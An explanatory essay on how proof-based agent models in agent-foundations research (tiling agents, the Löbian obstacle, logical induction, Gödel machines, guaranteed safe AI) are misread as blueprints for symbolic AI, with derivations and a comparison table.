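# The misreading of logic models in agent foundations as plans for symbolic AI

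## Proof-based agents and symbolic AI

Some AI safety researchers study imaginary agents that act only on what they can prove from a fixed set of axioms. Readers have often mistaken these agents for proposed designs and concluded that the researchers expect or want advanced AI to consist of theorem provers and other hand-written logical systems.

Whether that conclusion is fair depends partly on what building AI out of logic has meant in practice, but more on what the imaginary agents do, which is less familiar and takes some mathematics to explain.

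### Symbolic AI, deep learning and theorem provers

Symbolic AI consists of explicit symbols and rules that people write by hand. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985, when its best-known commercial products, expert systems, were near their height. To make an expert system, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, applied several hundred such rules to a patient's symptoms and laboratory results to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend an antibiotic. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, took the approach much further. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense facts in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. In systems like these, people wrote every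 rule and fact, and anyone who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to the rules behind it.

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, trains large neural networks on data. Such a network consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly nudges them to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing a cat or forming a plural. Instead, what the network learns is spread across those numbers, which researchers can interpret only in part.

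Some writers use "GOFAI" for everything that is not deep learning, including a good deal of statistics, evolutionary algorithms and all pure theory about ideal reasoners. Under that definition, calling a piece of mathematics symbolic AI means very little, since hardly any mathematics consists of training a network. The label has some meaning in its strict sense, which covers only hand-written symbols and rules.

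A theorem prover is a program that searches for, or checks, formal proofs from stated axioms. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking one is mechanical, though finding one can be arbitrarily hard. One of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist (1956), was a theorem prover that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote to prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. This history gives readers a reason to associate agents that act on proofs with symbolic AI. The association is weaker now because neural networks can do the searching and leave only the checking to hand-written code.

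### Agent foundations and MIRI

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and trust itself, done mostly in the hope of making advanced AI safe. The organization most closely associated with it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By its own account, MIRI took its present name in 2013, worked mainly on foundational mathematical problems from then until 2018, and later turned to public outreach and AI governance.

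*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research programme of the middle years. It describes three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the first challenge, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", which was MIRI's name at the time for much of this work. The heading covers four topics. Realistic world-models are about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Decision theory is about what makes one available action the best. Logical uncertainty concerns reasoning by someone who cannot work out all the consequences of what they know. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent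 than itself. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind smarter than their own.

On the web page of the same title, MIRI describes the subject as "the basic conceptual tools and theory" most likely to help people engineer beneficial systems later. MIRI added the phrase "agent foundations" to the title only in July 2016. According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute made the change because it was about to start a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, and needed to tell the two apart.

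The logic model that has probably done most to define the field for outsiders comes from the study of Vingean reflection. People may write a moderately intelligent program that improves itself, or builds a better successor that builds a better one again, rather than write a superintelligent program directly. In that case, everything that follows depends on whether the first program judged its successor correctly.

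### The tiling agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formalized this worry in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves the construction of successors that share its goals and its way of deciding, so the same pattern repeats across generations, like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, working with the mathematicians Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at the first.

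Their basic agent has three parts: a theory T, a goal G, and a rule for acting. T is a set of axioms together with the rules of first-order logic, and it is strong enough to do arithmetic and to describe the agent's surroundings. G is a statement in the language of T. Under the rule, the agent performs an action b only if it finds a proof in T of "if I do b, then G". If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which the model treats as harmless.

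Suppose such an agent operates the gates of a dam, and G is the statement that the reservoir never overflows. Before opening a gate, the agent must prove that doing so keeps the reservoir from overflowing. Suppose it can also hand the controls to a new program. The new program is faster and will have more recent measurements, but it has the same goal, uses the same theory T and follows the same rule of action. Handing over the controls is also an action, so the first agent needs a proof in T that the reservoir will never overflow if it hands them over.

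It can get most of the way. By reading the successor's source code, the agent can establish that the successor will do b only if it has a proof in T that b is safe, where "safe" abbreviates "if the successor does b, then G". What the agent needs is a slightly different fact, that the successor will do b only if b *is* safe. To pass from the first to the second it needs a bridge, for every action b:

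If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

If the parent agent could work out in advance every action the successor would ever take and find the proof for each one itself, it would not have to rely on proofs it has not seen, and so would not need the bridge. But it would then gain nothing by building the successor, because it would already know everything the successor would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, and they follow it in the model by letting the parent reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, as "every action the successor takes".

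Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, recast the problem in a form closer to software. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a safe default for every situation, and a suggester, an intelligent component that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it uses the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares require the suggester to be a deterministic algorithm and specify nothing else about its internals.

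They then ask whether an agent of this kind can approve a successor of the same kind, and they give the full argument. In each future situation, the successor either falls back or acts on a verified proof. If it falls back, it does exactly as well as its fallback policy. If it acts on a proof, it does at least as well, *given that what T proves is true*. Either way, the successor does no worse than its fallback, so the handover is justified if the new fallback is no worse than the old one. The same argument persuades human designers to use the architecture. Every step is sound, and every step except the one in italics can be proved in T.

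### Löb's theorem

The trouble with that step comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that, for any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic and any statement X, if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X.

Löb's theorem implies that T proves "if T proves X, then X" only when T proves X itself. This is surprising at first, because one would expect any decent theory to prove that statement for every X, as a modest claim about its own reliability. T does prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and a conditional follows from its conclusion.

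The derivation is short. Write □X for the statement that T proves X. Since formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, □X is itself a statement of arithmetic, and T can contain proofs about it. Three facts hold for any such T:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X. (A proof is a finite object, and T can verify it by calculation.)
- T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. (Two proofs can be joined into one.)
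- T proves that □X implies □□X. (This is the first fact over again, now as a theorem of T.)

One more ingredient is a self-referring sentence. By a standard construction due to Kurt Gödel, for any X there is a sentence L which T proves equivalent to "□L → X". In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X". Now suppose that T proves □X → X. The steps are these:

1. T proves L → (□L → X), by the construction of L.
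2. By the first fact, T proves that line 1 is provable: □(L → (□L → X)).
3. By the second fact, applied twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □X).
4. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give □L → □X.
6. Line 5 and the supposition □X → X give □L → X.
7. But "□L → X" is equivalent to L. So T has just proved L.
8. By the first fact, T proves □L.
9. Lines 6 and 8 give X.

The derivation does not depend on what X is about. In provability logic, logicians study the box itself and use the theorem as an axiom, □(□A → A) → □A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* adds this axiom to a basic modal logic to obtain the system GL.

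Suppose the agent's designers add the bridge to T as a general principle, so that T proves "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every statement, including that 0 = 1, that opening the gates keeps the reservoir from overflowing, and that leaving them shut does too. The agent still follows its rule of action, but the rule no longer excludes anything.

Adding the bridge only for the statements the agent needs, those about the safety of actions, does not help. Fallenstein and Soares point out that Löb's theorem applies equally to this restricted principle, so T proves every one of those statements. In their version, it would follow that any action is at least as good as the fallback, which was chosen to be safe, whatever the successor observes.

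Without the bridge, T stays consistent (if it was consistent before), but the approval argument lacks a step. The agent has no proof that handing over to a successor with the same axioms, goal and rule of action meets the goal, so it does not hand over. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. In the straightforward set-up, a consistent proof-based agent cannot trust a successor that reasons with the same axioms, and it fails to approve even changes that any human would consider obviously safe.

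This result is compatible with T being perfectly sound. The agent's human designers may have excellent grounds to believe that everything T proves is true, and may have chosen T for that reason. But the agent cannot use that belief, because it needs a proof in T for every decision and the belief is not a theorem of T.

The same limit applies to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. It closely resembles the suggester and verifier. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine cannot justify switching to another Gödel machine that checks proofs with the same theory, and that it could avoid this problem only by accepting successors with weaker theories.

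### A button that nobody presses

Excess trust also causes a failure that can be described without formulas, and Fallenstein and Soares use it to explain why the missing bridge is more than a nuisance. In their example, an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

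They call this the procrastination paradox. Each stage of the agent trusts the next stage's reasoning and leaves the button to it, so no stage ever presses it. Adding the bridge to T turns this whole chain of deferrals into a formal proof. With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the Löbian obstacle blocks the proof, so in this example the agent cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must therefore let an agent trust its successors enough to hand over sensibly, but not in a way that lets it put things off indefinitely.

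### Ladders of theories

The simplest workaround is to let each successor use a slightly weaker theory than its parent. The sequence of theories starts with an ordinary theory, T(0). Each later theory, T(k+1), is T(k) plus the assumption that T(k) is sound, which means that for every statement X, "if T(k) proves X, then X".

An agent that uses T(3) can approve a successor that uses T(2), because T(3) includes the assumption that T(2) is sound. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since the two theories differ. The successor can hand over to an agent with T(1), which can hand over to one with T(0). The agent with T(0) inherits the goal but cannot delegate it, because it has no lower theory whose soundness it can assume and cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts at T(7), which allows seven rewrites.

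Starting from a stronger theory delays the end of the sequence but does not prevent it. Even if the first agent uses a theory stronger than every T(k), its first successor must use T(k) for some particular k, and only finitely many steps down remain from there. Each generation can also prove strictly less than its parent, because T(k+1) proves that T(k) is consistent and T(k) does not. This is odd, since each generation is supposed to be smarter than the last.

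Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the decline, both with peculiar side effects. One turns the ladder upside down, so that each theory trusts the one above it and the supply of theories never runs out. The plain version fails because the theories differ only in their numbering, so the bottom theory can prove that any proof of its own becomes a proof in the next theory up once every level number goes up by one. Trusting the next theory then amounts to trusting itself, and Löb's theorem applies again. To block this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a condition to the trust at each level n, roughly that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as standard set theory. A routine calculation confirms the condition for any particular n, but the bottom theory cannot prove it for all n together, so the renumbering argument fails.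 As a side effect, the bottom theory proves that the condition fails for some n. An agent that used this theory could keep handing over indefinitely, but it would be committed to the false conclusion that set theory is inconsistent.

The other construction introduces a number, κ, about which the theory contains almost no information. If κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ holds for κ − 1. So when a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Someone reasoning outside the theory can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, so the trust can last for any desired number of steps. But κ is unexplained within the theory, and it is hard to say what statements about it would mean as an agent's beliefs.

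Fallenstein soon improved on the first of these. Fallenstein and Soares report an infinite sequence of theories, each proving only true statements, in which every theory contains the bridge for the next one up. The bridge can cover only statements of the form "for every time t, a certain condition holds up to time t", where a computer could check the condition for each t. In a world a computer can simulate, one such condition is that the reservoir has not overflowed by time t. This excludes some statements, but many statements about safety have the required form, and the agent no longer has to accept a falsehood. Fallenstein and Soares still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

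### What the 2013 model leaves open

The first four chapters of the tiling paper cover the Löbian obstacle. The later chapters cover two problems that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered deeper and did not solve.

One difficulty is probability. A proof stays valid however much the agent learns afterwards, a property logicians call monotonicity. The parent's guarantee about its successor depends on this property, because the successor will know things that the parent does not. Probabilistic judgments lack it. One new observation can make an action that looked excellent look terrible, so a successor with more information may rightly reject what its parent would have chosen, and the parent has no fixed fact on which to base a guarantee. The paper contains what its abstract calls "a very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and leaves the general decision rule open. *Understanding Trust*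 (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

The other problem is that an agent with finite computing time cannot pick the best of all possible actions. It might settle for any action that clears some threshold, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff judged that rule too weak, and a successor that clears the threshold might indeed be far worse than one the parent could have built with a little more effort. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches programs when switching is provably better than continuing, but they thought this rule was underspecified.

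What remains, once these cases are set aside, is a model with three strong idealizations, and they are the features that readers take for a design. The agent represents everything it knows in first-order logic, as axioms and their consequences. It has no limit on its search for proofs; the mathematics concerns which proofs exist, and the time needed to find them plays no part. And in the basic version it inhabits a known, deterministic world, one in which its axioms are correct and an action has a definite result that a proof can establish. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later allow the world to be partly unknown, while keeping it deterministic.)

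Someone who took these as engineering requirements would arrive at something like Cyc with flawless axioms and unlimited time to search for proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The mathematics also contains no axioms about dams, reservoirs or any other part of the physical world, and no method for finding a proof in a reasonable time. Someone building a system like Cyc would have to supply both first.

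## What the misreading claims, and what it is confused with

### Four separate claims

A reader who takes the tiling agent for a blueprint may be making any of four claims. The first is a forecast that advanced AI will be a theorem prover, or at least a system built out of logic. The second is a preference that people should build it that way, whether or not they do. The third is that the researchers plan to build such a system themselves. The fourth is a claim of dependence, that the researchers' results matter only if advanced AI is logic-based.

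Each of these can be true while the other three are false. In the 1980s an investor could expect expert systems to take over office work, dislike the prospect and have no part in it. A safety engineer may wish that AI worked like MYCIN, because people could trace every conclusion to a rule, yet build nothing and expect neural networks to win. A company may build a theorem prover because a customer ordered one, though its engineers would rather train a network and doubt that provers have a future. If what these people discovered about reasoning also applied to neural networks, dependence would be false in all three cases. A mathematician might prove a theorem that applies only to agents that act on formal proofs, without expecting, wanting or building such agents.

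People's own statements are good evidence about the forecast, the preference and the plan, because these concern what people believe and intend. Dependence concerns the mathematics. If a theorem rests on an assumption that no neural network satisfies, the problem remains even if its author disclaims any interest in theorem provers. Dependence is therefore the most serious of the four for anyone deciding whether to fund or read the work.

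Dependence also leads naturally to the forecast. A reader who accepts dependence thinks results about proof-based agents are useless unless AI is going to be proof-based. Since the researchers evidently think the results are useful, a charitable reader concludes that they expect proof-based AI. That inference is reasonable given dependence, but it doesn't support dependence itself. A reader who keeps assuming dependence will also be baffled when the researchers deny the forecast, because they will seem to be working on something they know is irrelevant.

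The confusion arises partly because "logic-based" can describe what a system is made of or how it reasons. Human mathematicians, for example, prove theorems with brains made of neurons. Löb's theorem is about theories, so a neural network restricted to actions it could prove safe in T would meet the Löbian obstacle just as a hand-written program would. Dependence is therefore false of that result if "logic-based" refers to what the system is made of. The claim has more force if the term refers to how the system reasons, because hardly anyone restricts a neural network in this way.

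### Understanding, verification and proof

People who believe none of the four claims may still say similar things. Three positions are easy to mistake for a belief in symbolic AI, and the dam from the tiling example shows how they differ.

Someone may want to understand in principle how a system reasons. For a program that operates the dam, this would mean understanding what makes a flood forecast well founded, or when a program should trust a forecast it will make tomorrow. The program could be a neural network, and this understanding need not include a proof that the particular network is safe.

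Someone else may want proofs about the system. Engineers might prove that a network's outputs can never raise the water above a certain level, given a model of the river and the gates. The network itself doesn't prove anything, and the engineers may not know why it selects one gate over another.

A third person may want a system that itself proves things, such as a controller that searches for a proof before it moves a gate. This position is closest to the misreading, but a neural network could still do the searching.

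Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee achieving another. A program can be very good at finding proofs even if nobody has verified it or understands how it finds them. A theory of good reasoning may provide no proofs about any system people have built, as is the case with logical induction.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Real reasoners learn such facts by calculating, and need sensible probabilities in the meantime.

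The theory treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

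Programs called traders bet against these prices. Each day, a trader produces a strategy for buying and selling shares. The strategy can depend on all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's success on day n by considering every assignment W of "true" and "false" to sentences, except the assignments ruled out by the theorems published by day n. Let V(n, W) be the value of the trader's cash and shares on day n if W were correct. The trader *exploits* the prices if the numbers V(n, W) have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not.

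The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the prices. A reasoner whose probabilities meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every new share is a sure gain of 50 cents, and the trader never risked more than it spent before that day, so the reasoner fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and the prices are 20 cents for φ and 30 cents for ψ. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in total under every remaining assignment, and a trader that can repeat the purchase indefinitely exploits the prices.

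Similar arguments yield most of the theory's results. If the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, holding at most one share at a time to limit its risk. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle. They must also come to reflect any pattern among theorems that an efficient program can detect, often long before the theorems are proved, since a trader could otherwise profit from the pattern.

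Self-reference causes trouble here too. Suppose a sentence amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced. At 50 cents or more, it is false and its shares are worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot switch a trader from buying to selling. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must then be a price at which it does neither. With this restriction, a logical inductor can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and learn to trust its future probabilities. This trust is probabilistic, but similar to the kind that the tiling agent lacks.

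The paper also shows that this criterion can be satisfied, by giving an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders and takes more of them into account each day. It caps each trader's losses with a budget, gives each trader a smaller weight than the last, and combines their orders into those of one trading firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount that day, whatever turns out to be true. These daily amounts shrink fast enough to keep the firm's total winnings within a fixed limit. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

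Garrabrant and colleagues call this algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". They also prove that no program can calculate, for an arbitrary theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible.

It is still easy to mistake the algorithm for a component of an AI. *My take on agent foundations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, calls it a "common misconception" that the goal is an advanced AI with a decision-theory module, a logical-induction module and so on. The post's author, who had not discussed the matter with MIRI, thinks such a design would fail. On the author's reading, the criterion is the important part, and the algorithm only shows that something can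 satisfy it. A successfully aligned advanced AI, on this reading, would reason in accordance with the criterion but look very little like the algorithm.

The paper mostly supports this reading. Garrabrant and colleagues expect practical systems to rely on heuristics and approximations, and they want an ideal to compare these with, just as researchers already relate some methods for training neural networks to ideal Bayesian inference. They do hope for descendants of the algorithm, and one experiment they suggest is a plan of sorts for a learning system. It would use a narrow domain and a set of very simple traders, and find roughly stable prices by gradient descent, the method people use to train neural networks.

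In the theory, a theorem prover is one possible source of the published theorems, which the inductor tries to predict before the prover proves them. The theory doesn't require a prover, because the sentences could just as well describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the inductor would then learn to predict the image.

So the dependence claim fails for logical induction, since the criterion applies to any computable way of producing an endless series of probabilities. The criterion's weakness is that changing the probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the series meets it. A neural network could therefore give absurd answers for a thousand years and still qualify, provided it improved afterwards, and no test of its answers could ever show that it had failed. The Alignment Forum post expresses the hope that people will use criteria like this one to formally verify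 systems, including those made of neural networks. For this criterion, they would have to prove something about the program that generates the answers, which is much harder than stating the criterion.

### The Gödel machine and its empirical descendant

Proof is part of the design of the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine is a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The other part searches for new code together with a proof that switching to it immediately has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

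The proofs start from axioms that someone has to write. These axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the initial program is, how the environment may respond and what counts as reward. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms is that the number in memory marking the machine's place in its program normally goes up by one at each step. Another is that total reward rises by three whenever a certain input arrives.

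Requiring a proof gives the machine a guarantee that ordinary trial and error cannot. If the machine keeps its current program, it can still find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better must take those later rewrites into account. Schmidhuber concludes that the switch is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. However, the machine cannot make any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Because of the Löbian obstacle, this rules out any switch to another Gödel machine with the same theory.

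Schmidhuber's machine is much nearer to a blueprint than the tiling agent is. He specifies the proof searcher's instructions one by one and wants the machine to rewrite itself only after a proof. The paper therefore contains a design and a preference, but neither implies the forecast that advanced AI will be a theorem prover. A learning algorithm may do all the machine's ordinary work, and a successful rewrite might remove the proof searcher altogether. The resulting AI would not be a theorem prover, even though a theorem prover had approved it.

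For two decades, engineers found no practical way to build such a machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version became feasible only with agents based on large language models, and those agents do not prove that their changes are improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. This looks like an obvious improvement, but a tool designed for a different set-up may confuse the agent. Whether it does depends on how the underlying model was trained, and cannot be settled from any available axioms.

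Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

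After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues kept the language models fixed, so all the gain came from changes to the surrounding code.

The name suggests that an idea from logic carried over to neural networks, and in part it did, since the program still rewrites itself and keeps the changes that pass a check. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem did not carry over, because a benchmark score can't show whether a better rewrite might have come later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can get stuck at a local optimum, and they keep the archive so that it can return to weaker agents that may lead to better ones. The theorem therefore depends on logic, but the general scheme does not, and anyone who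 asks whether "the Gödel machine" is relevant to modern AI needs to specify which they mean.

Later systems have moved slightly back towards the original aim. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. This is a better proxy for the long-run effects of a change, which a Gödel machine is meant to assess, but it is still a measurement rather than a proof.

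### Proofs about systems of any kind

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proof for a different purpose, to give safety-critical AI a quantitative guarantee. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

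For the dam, the specification might be that the reservoir never overflows, and the world model would cover rainfall, the river and the gates. The controller could be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "agnostic" about how people produce the core AI system, since the guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model. One of their examples is a language model that translates C programs into Rust, with a proof that each translation behaves like the original.

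The verifier does not always have to produce a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. They ask for at least level 8, which requires a known limit on how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested. At level 9 the verifier supplies a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. People don't have to follow such a proof, because they can rely on a program of a few hundred lines to check it.

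Most objections concern the world model. A proof about a dam is only as reliable as the equations for the river, and an economy or a crowd is harder to model than a river. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can be discouragingly low. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is about 37% after a thousand steps.

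They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but it does not show that people could read or audit such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect some conflict between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour. To deal with this, they suggest specifying a range of things people might do and requiring safety for all of them.

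One strand of the programme comes closer to what the misreading describes. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that developers replace neural networks, in whole systems or in key modules, with verifiable conventional software. They do prefer systems without neural networks at their core, but their proposal is not a return to expert systems, because an AI would write the software or an automated tool would extract it from a trained network.

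### Neural networks that write formal proofs

By 2026 neural networks were themselves producing formal proofs at very large scale. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in Lean, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step. According to Lean's website, the AI system AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems in the Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult undergraduate mathematics contest.

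The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude, the company's language model. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper that people could read. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

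The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. To check validity, people ran several independently written checkers as well as Lean's own kernel. A formal proof that assumes set theory shows that two of the checkers will never accept an invalid argument.

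Nobody had to trust Claude, or even Alpöge, to accept the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them. This setup resembles Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and verifier, except that their verifier controls whether an agent may act, while Lean checks only whether a theorem follows.

The forecast "advanced AI will be a theorem prover" now looks half right. Claude searched for formal proofs and found one, as a theorem prover does. But Claude is a neural network, and the hand-written part of the process was mainly the checking software and the mathematical library. The misreading's forecast is about how advanced AI will be built, and this case counts against it.

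The case also shows how the three neighbouring positions differ. Claude is a system that proves things. The proof is about prime numbers, so it offers no assurance about how Claude behaves. It has also brought little understanding so far because, as Torres points out, the checks establish that the code proves the theorem but don't explain why the theorem is true.

The result suggests that finding very long formal proofs may no longer be the main difficulty for those who want proofs about AI systems, but it doesn't make it easier to state what to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts could vet it because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means. There is no comparable agreement on a formal definition of harm.

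### The cases compared

In the table, "logic-based" refers to what a system consists of, except where an entry specifies otherwise.

| Case | Forecast: advanced AI will be logic-based | Preference: it should be | Plan: to build it that way | Dependence: results matter only if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No. Garrabrant and colleagues expect practical systems to use heuristics and approximations | No. The criterion is a standard for reasoning, whatever does the reasoning | No. The algorithm shows only that something can meet the criterion | No, though the criterion constrains only the endless run |
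| Gödel machine | Does not follow from the design, since a rewrite could remove the proof searcher | Yes, for the step that approves rewrites | Yes, as a detailed design on paper | Yes for the optimality theorem, no for the idea of checked self-rewriting |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No. Its agents run on neural networks | No. Zhang and colleagues consider the proof requirement impractical | No. They built a system that relies on tests | No. The results are test scores of neural agents |
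| Guaranteed safe AI | No. The core system may be of any kind | Only in the strand that would replace neural networks with verified software | Only in that strand; elsewhere the plan is for a verifier | No. The guarantee can cover a system nobody can interpret |
| Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Wrong about what the system consists of, right about what it can do | Not involved | No. A neural network writes the proof and Lean checks it | No. Lean checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it |

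## How the misreading arose

Researchers at MIRI argued publicly that a safe AI might have to prove things about itself. They also called for AI components designed to be transparent, worked on theorem provers, and for some years used phrases like "provably correct". This gave readers some reason to take the tiling agent for a blueprint. The strength of that reason depends on which of the four claims each statement supports, and most support only one.

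### Why small risks add up

Yudkowsky gave the main argument for proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that introduced the tiling paper. An AI that improves itself may change its own code many times. Suppose each change carries a small chance p of catastrophe, independent of the others. The probability of getting through n changes safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 37% after a million changes and about one in 22,000 after ten million.

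Benja Fallenstein worked with MIRI on the Löbian obstacle. In a 2013 MIRI interview by Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, Fallenstein said that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a self-modifying system to have a 99% chance of success (*Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*). This is correct for a billion rewrites.

Testing can hardly establish that a risk is extremely low. To be 95% sure that a risk is below one in a million, engineers need about three million independent trials without a failure. For one in 100 billion, they need about 300 billion. In both cases, every trial has to resemble the real case. Yudkowsky concluded that average performance on test problems was the wrong standard for changes that might affect how an AI represents or interprets its goals.

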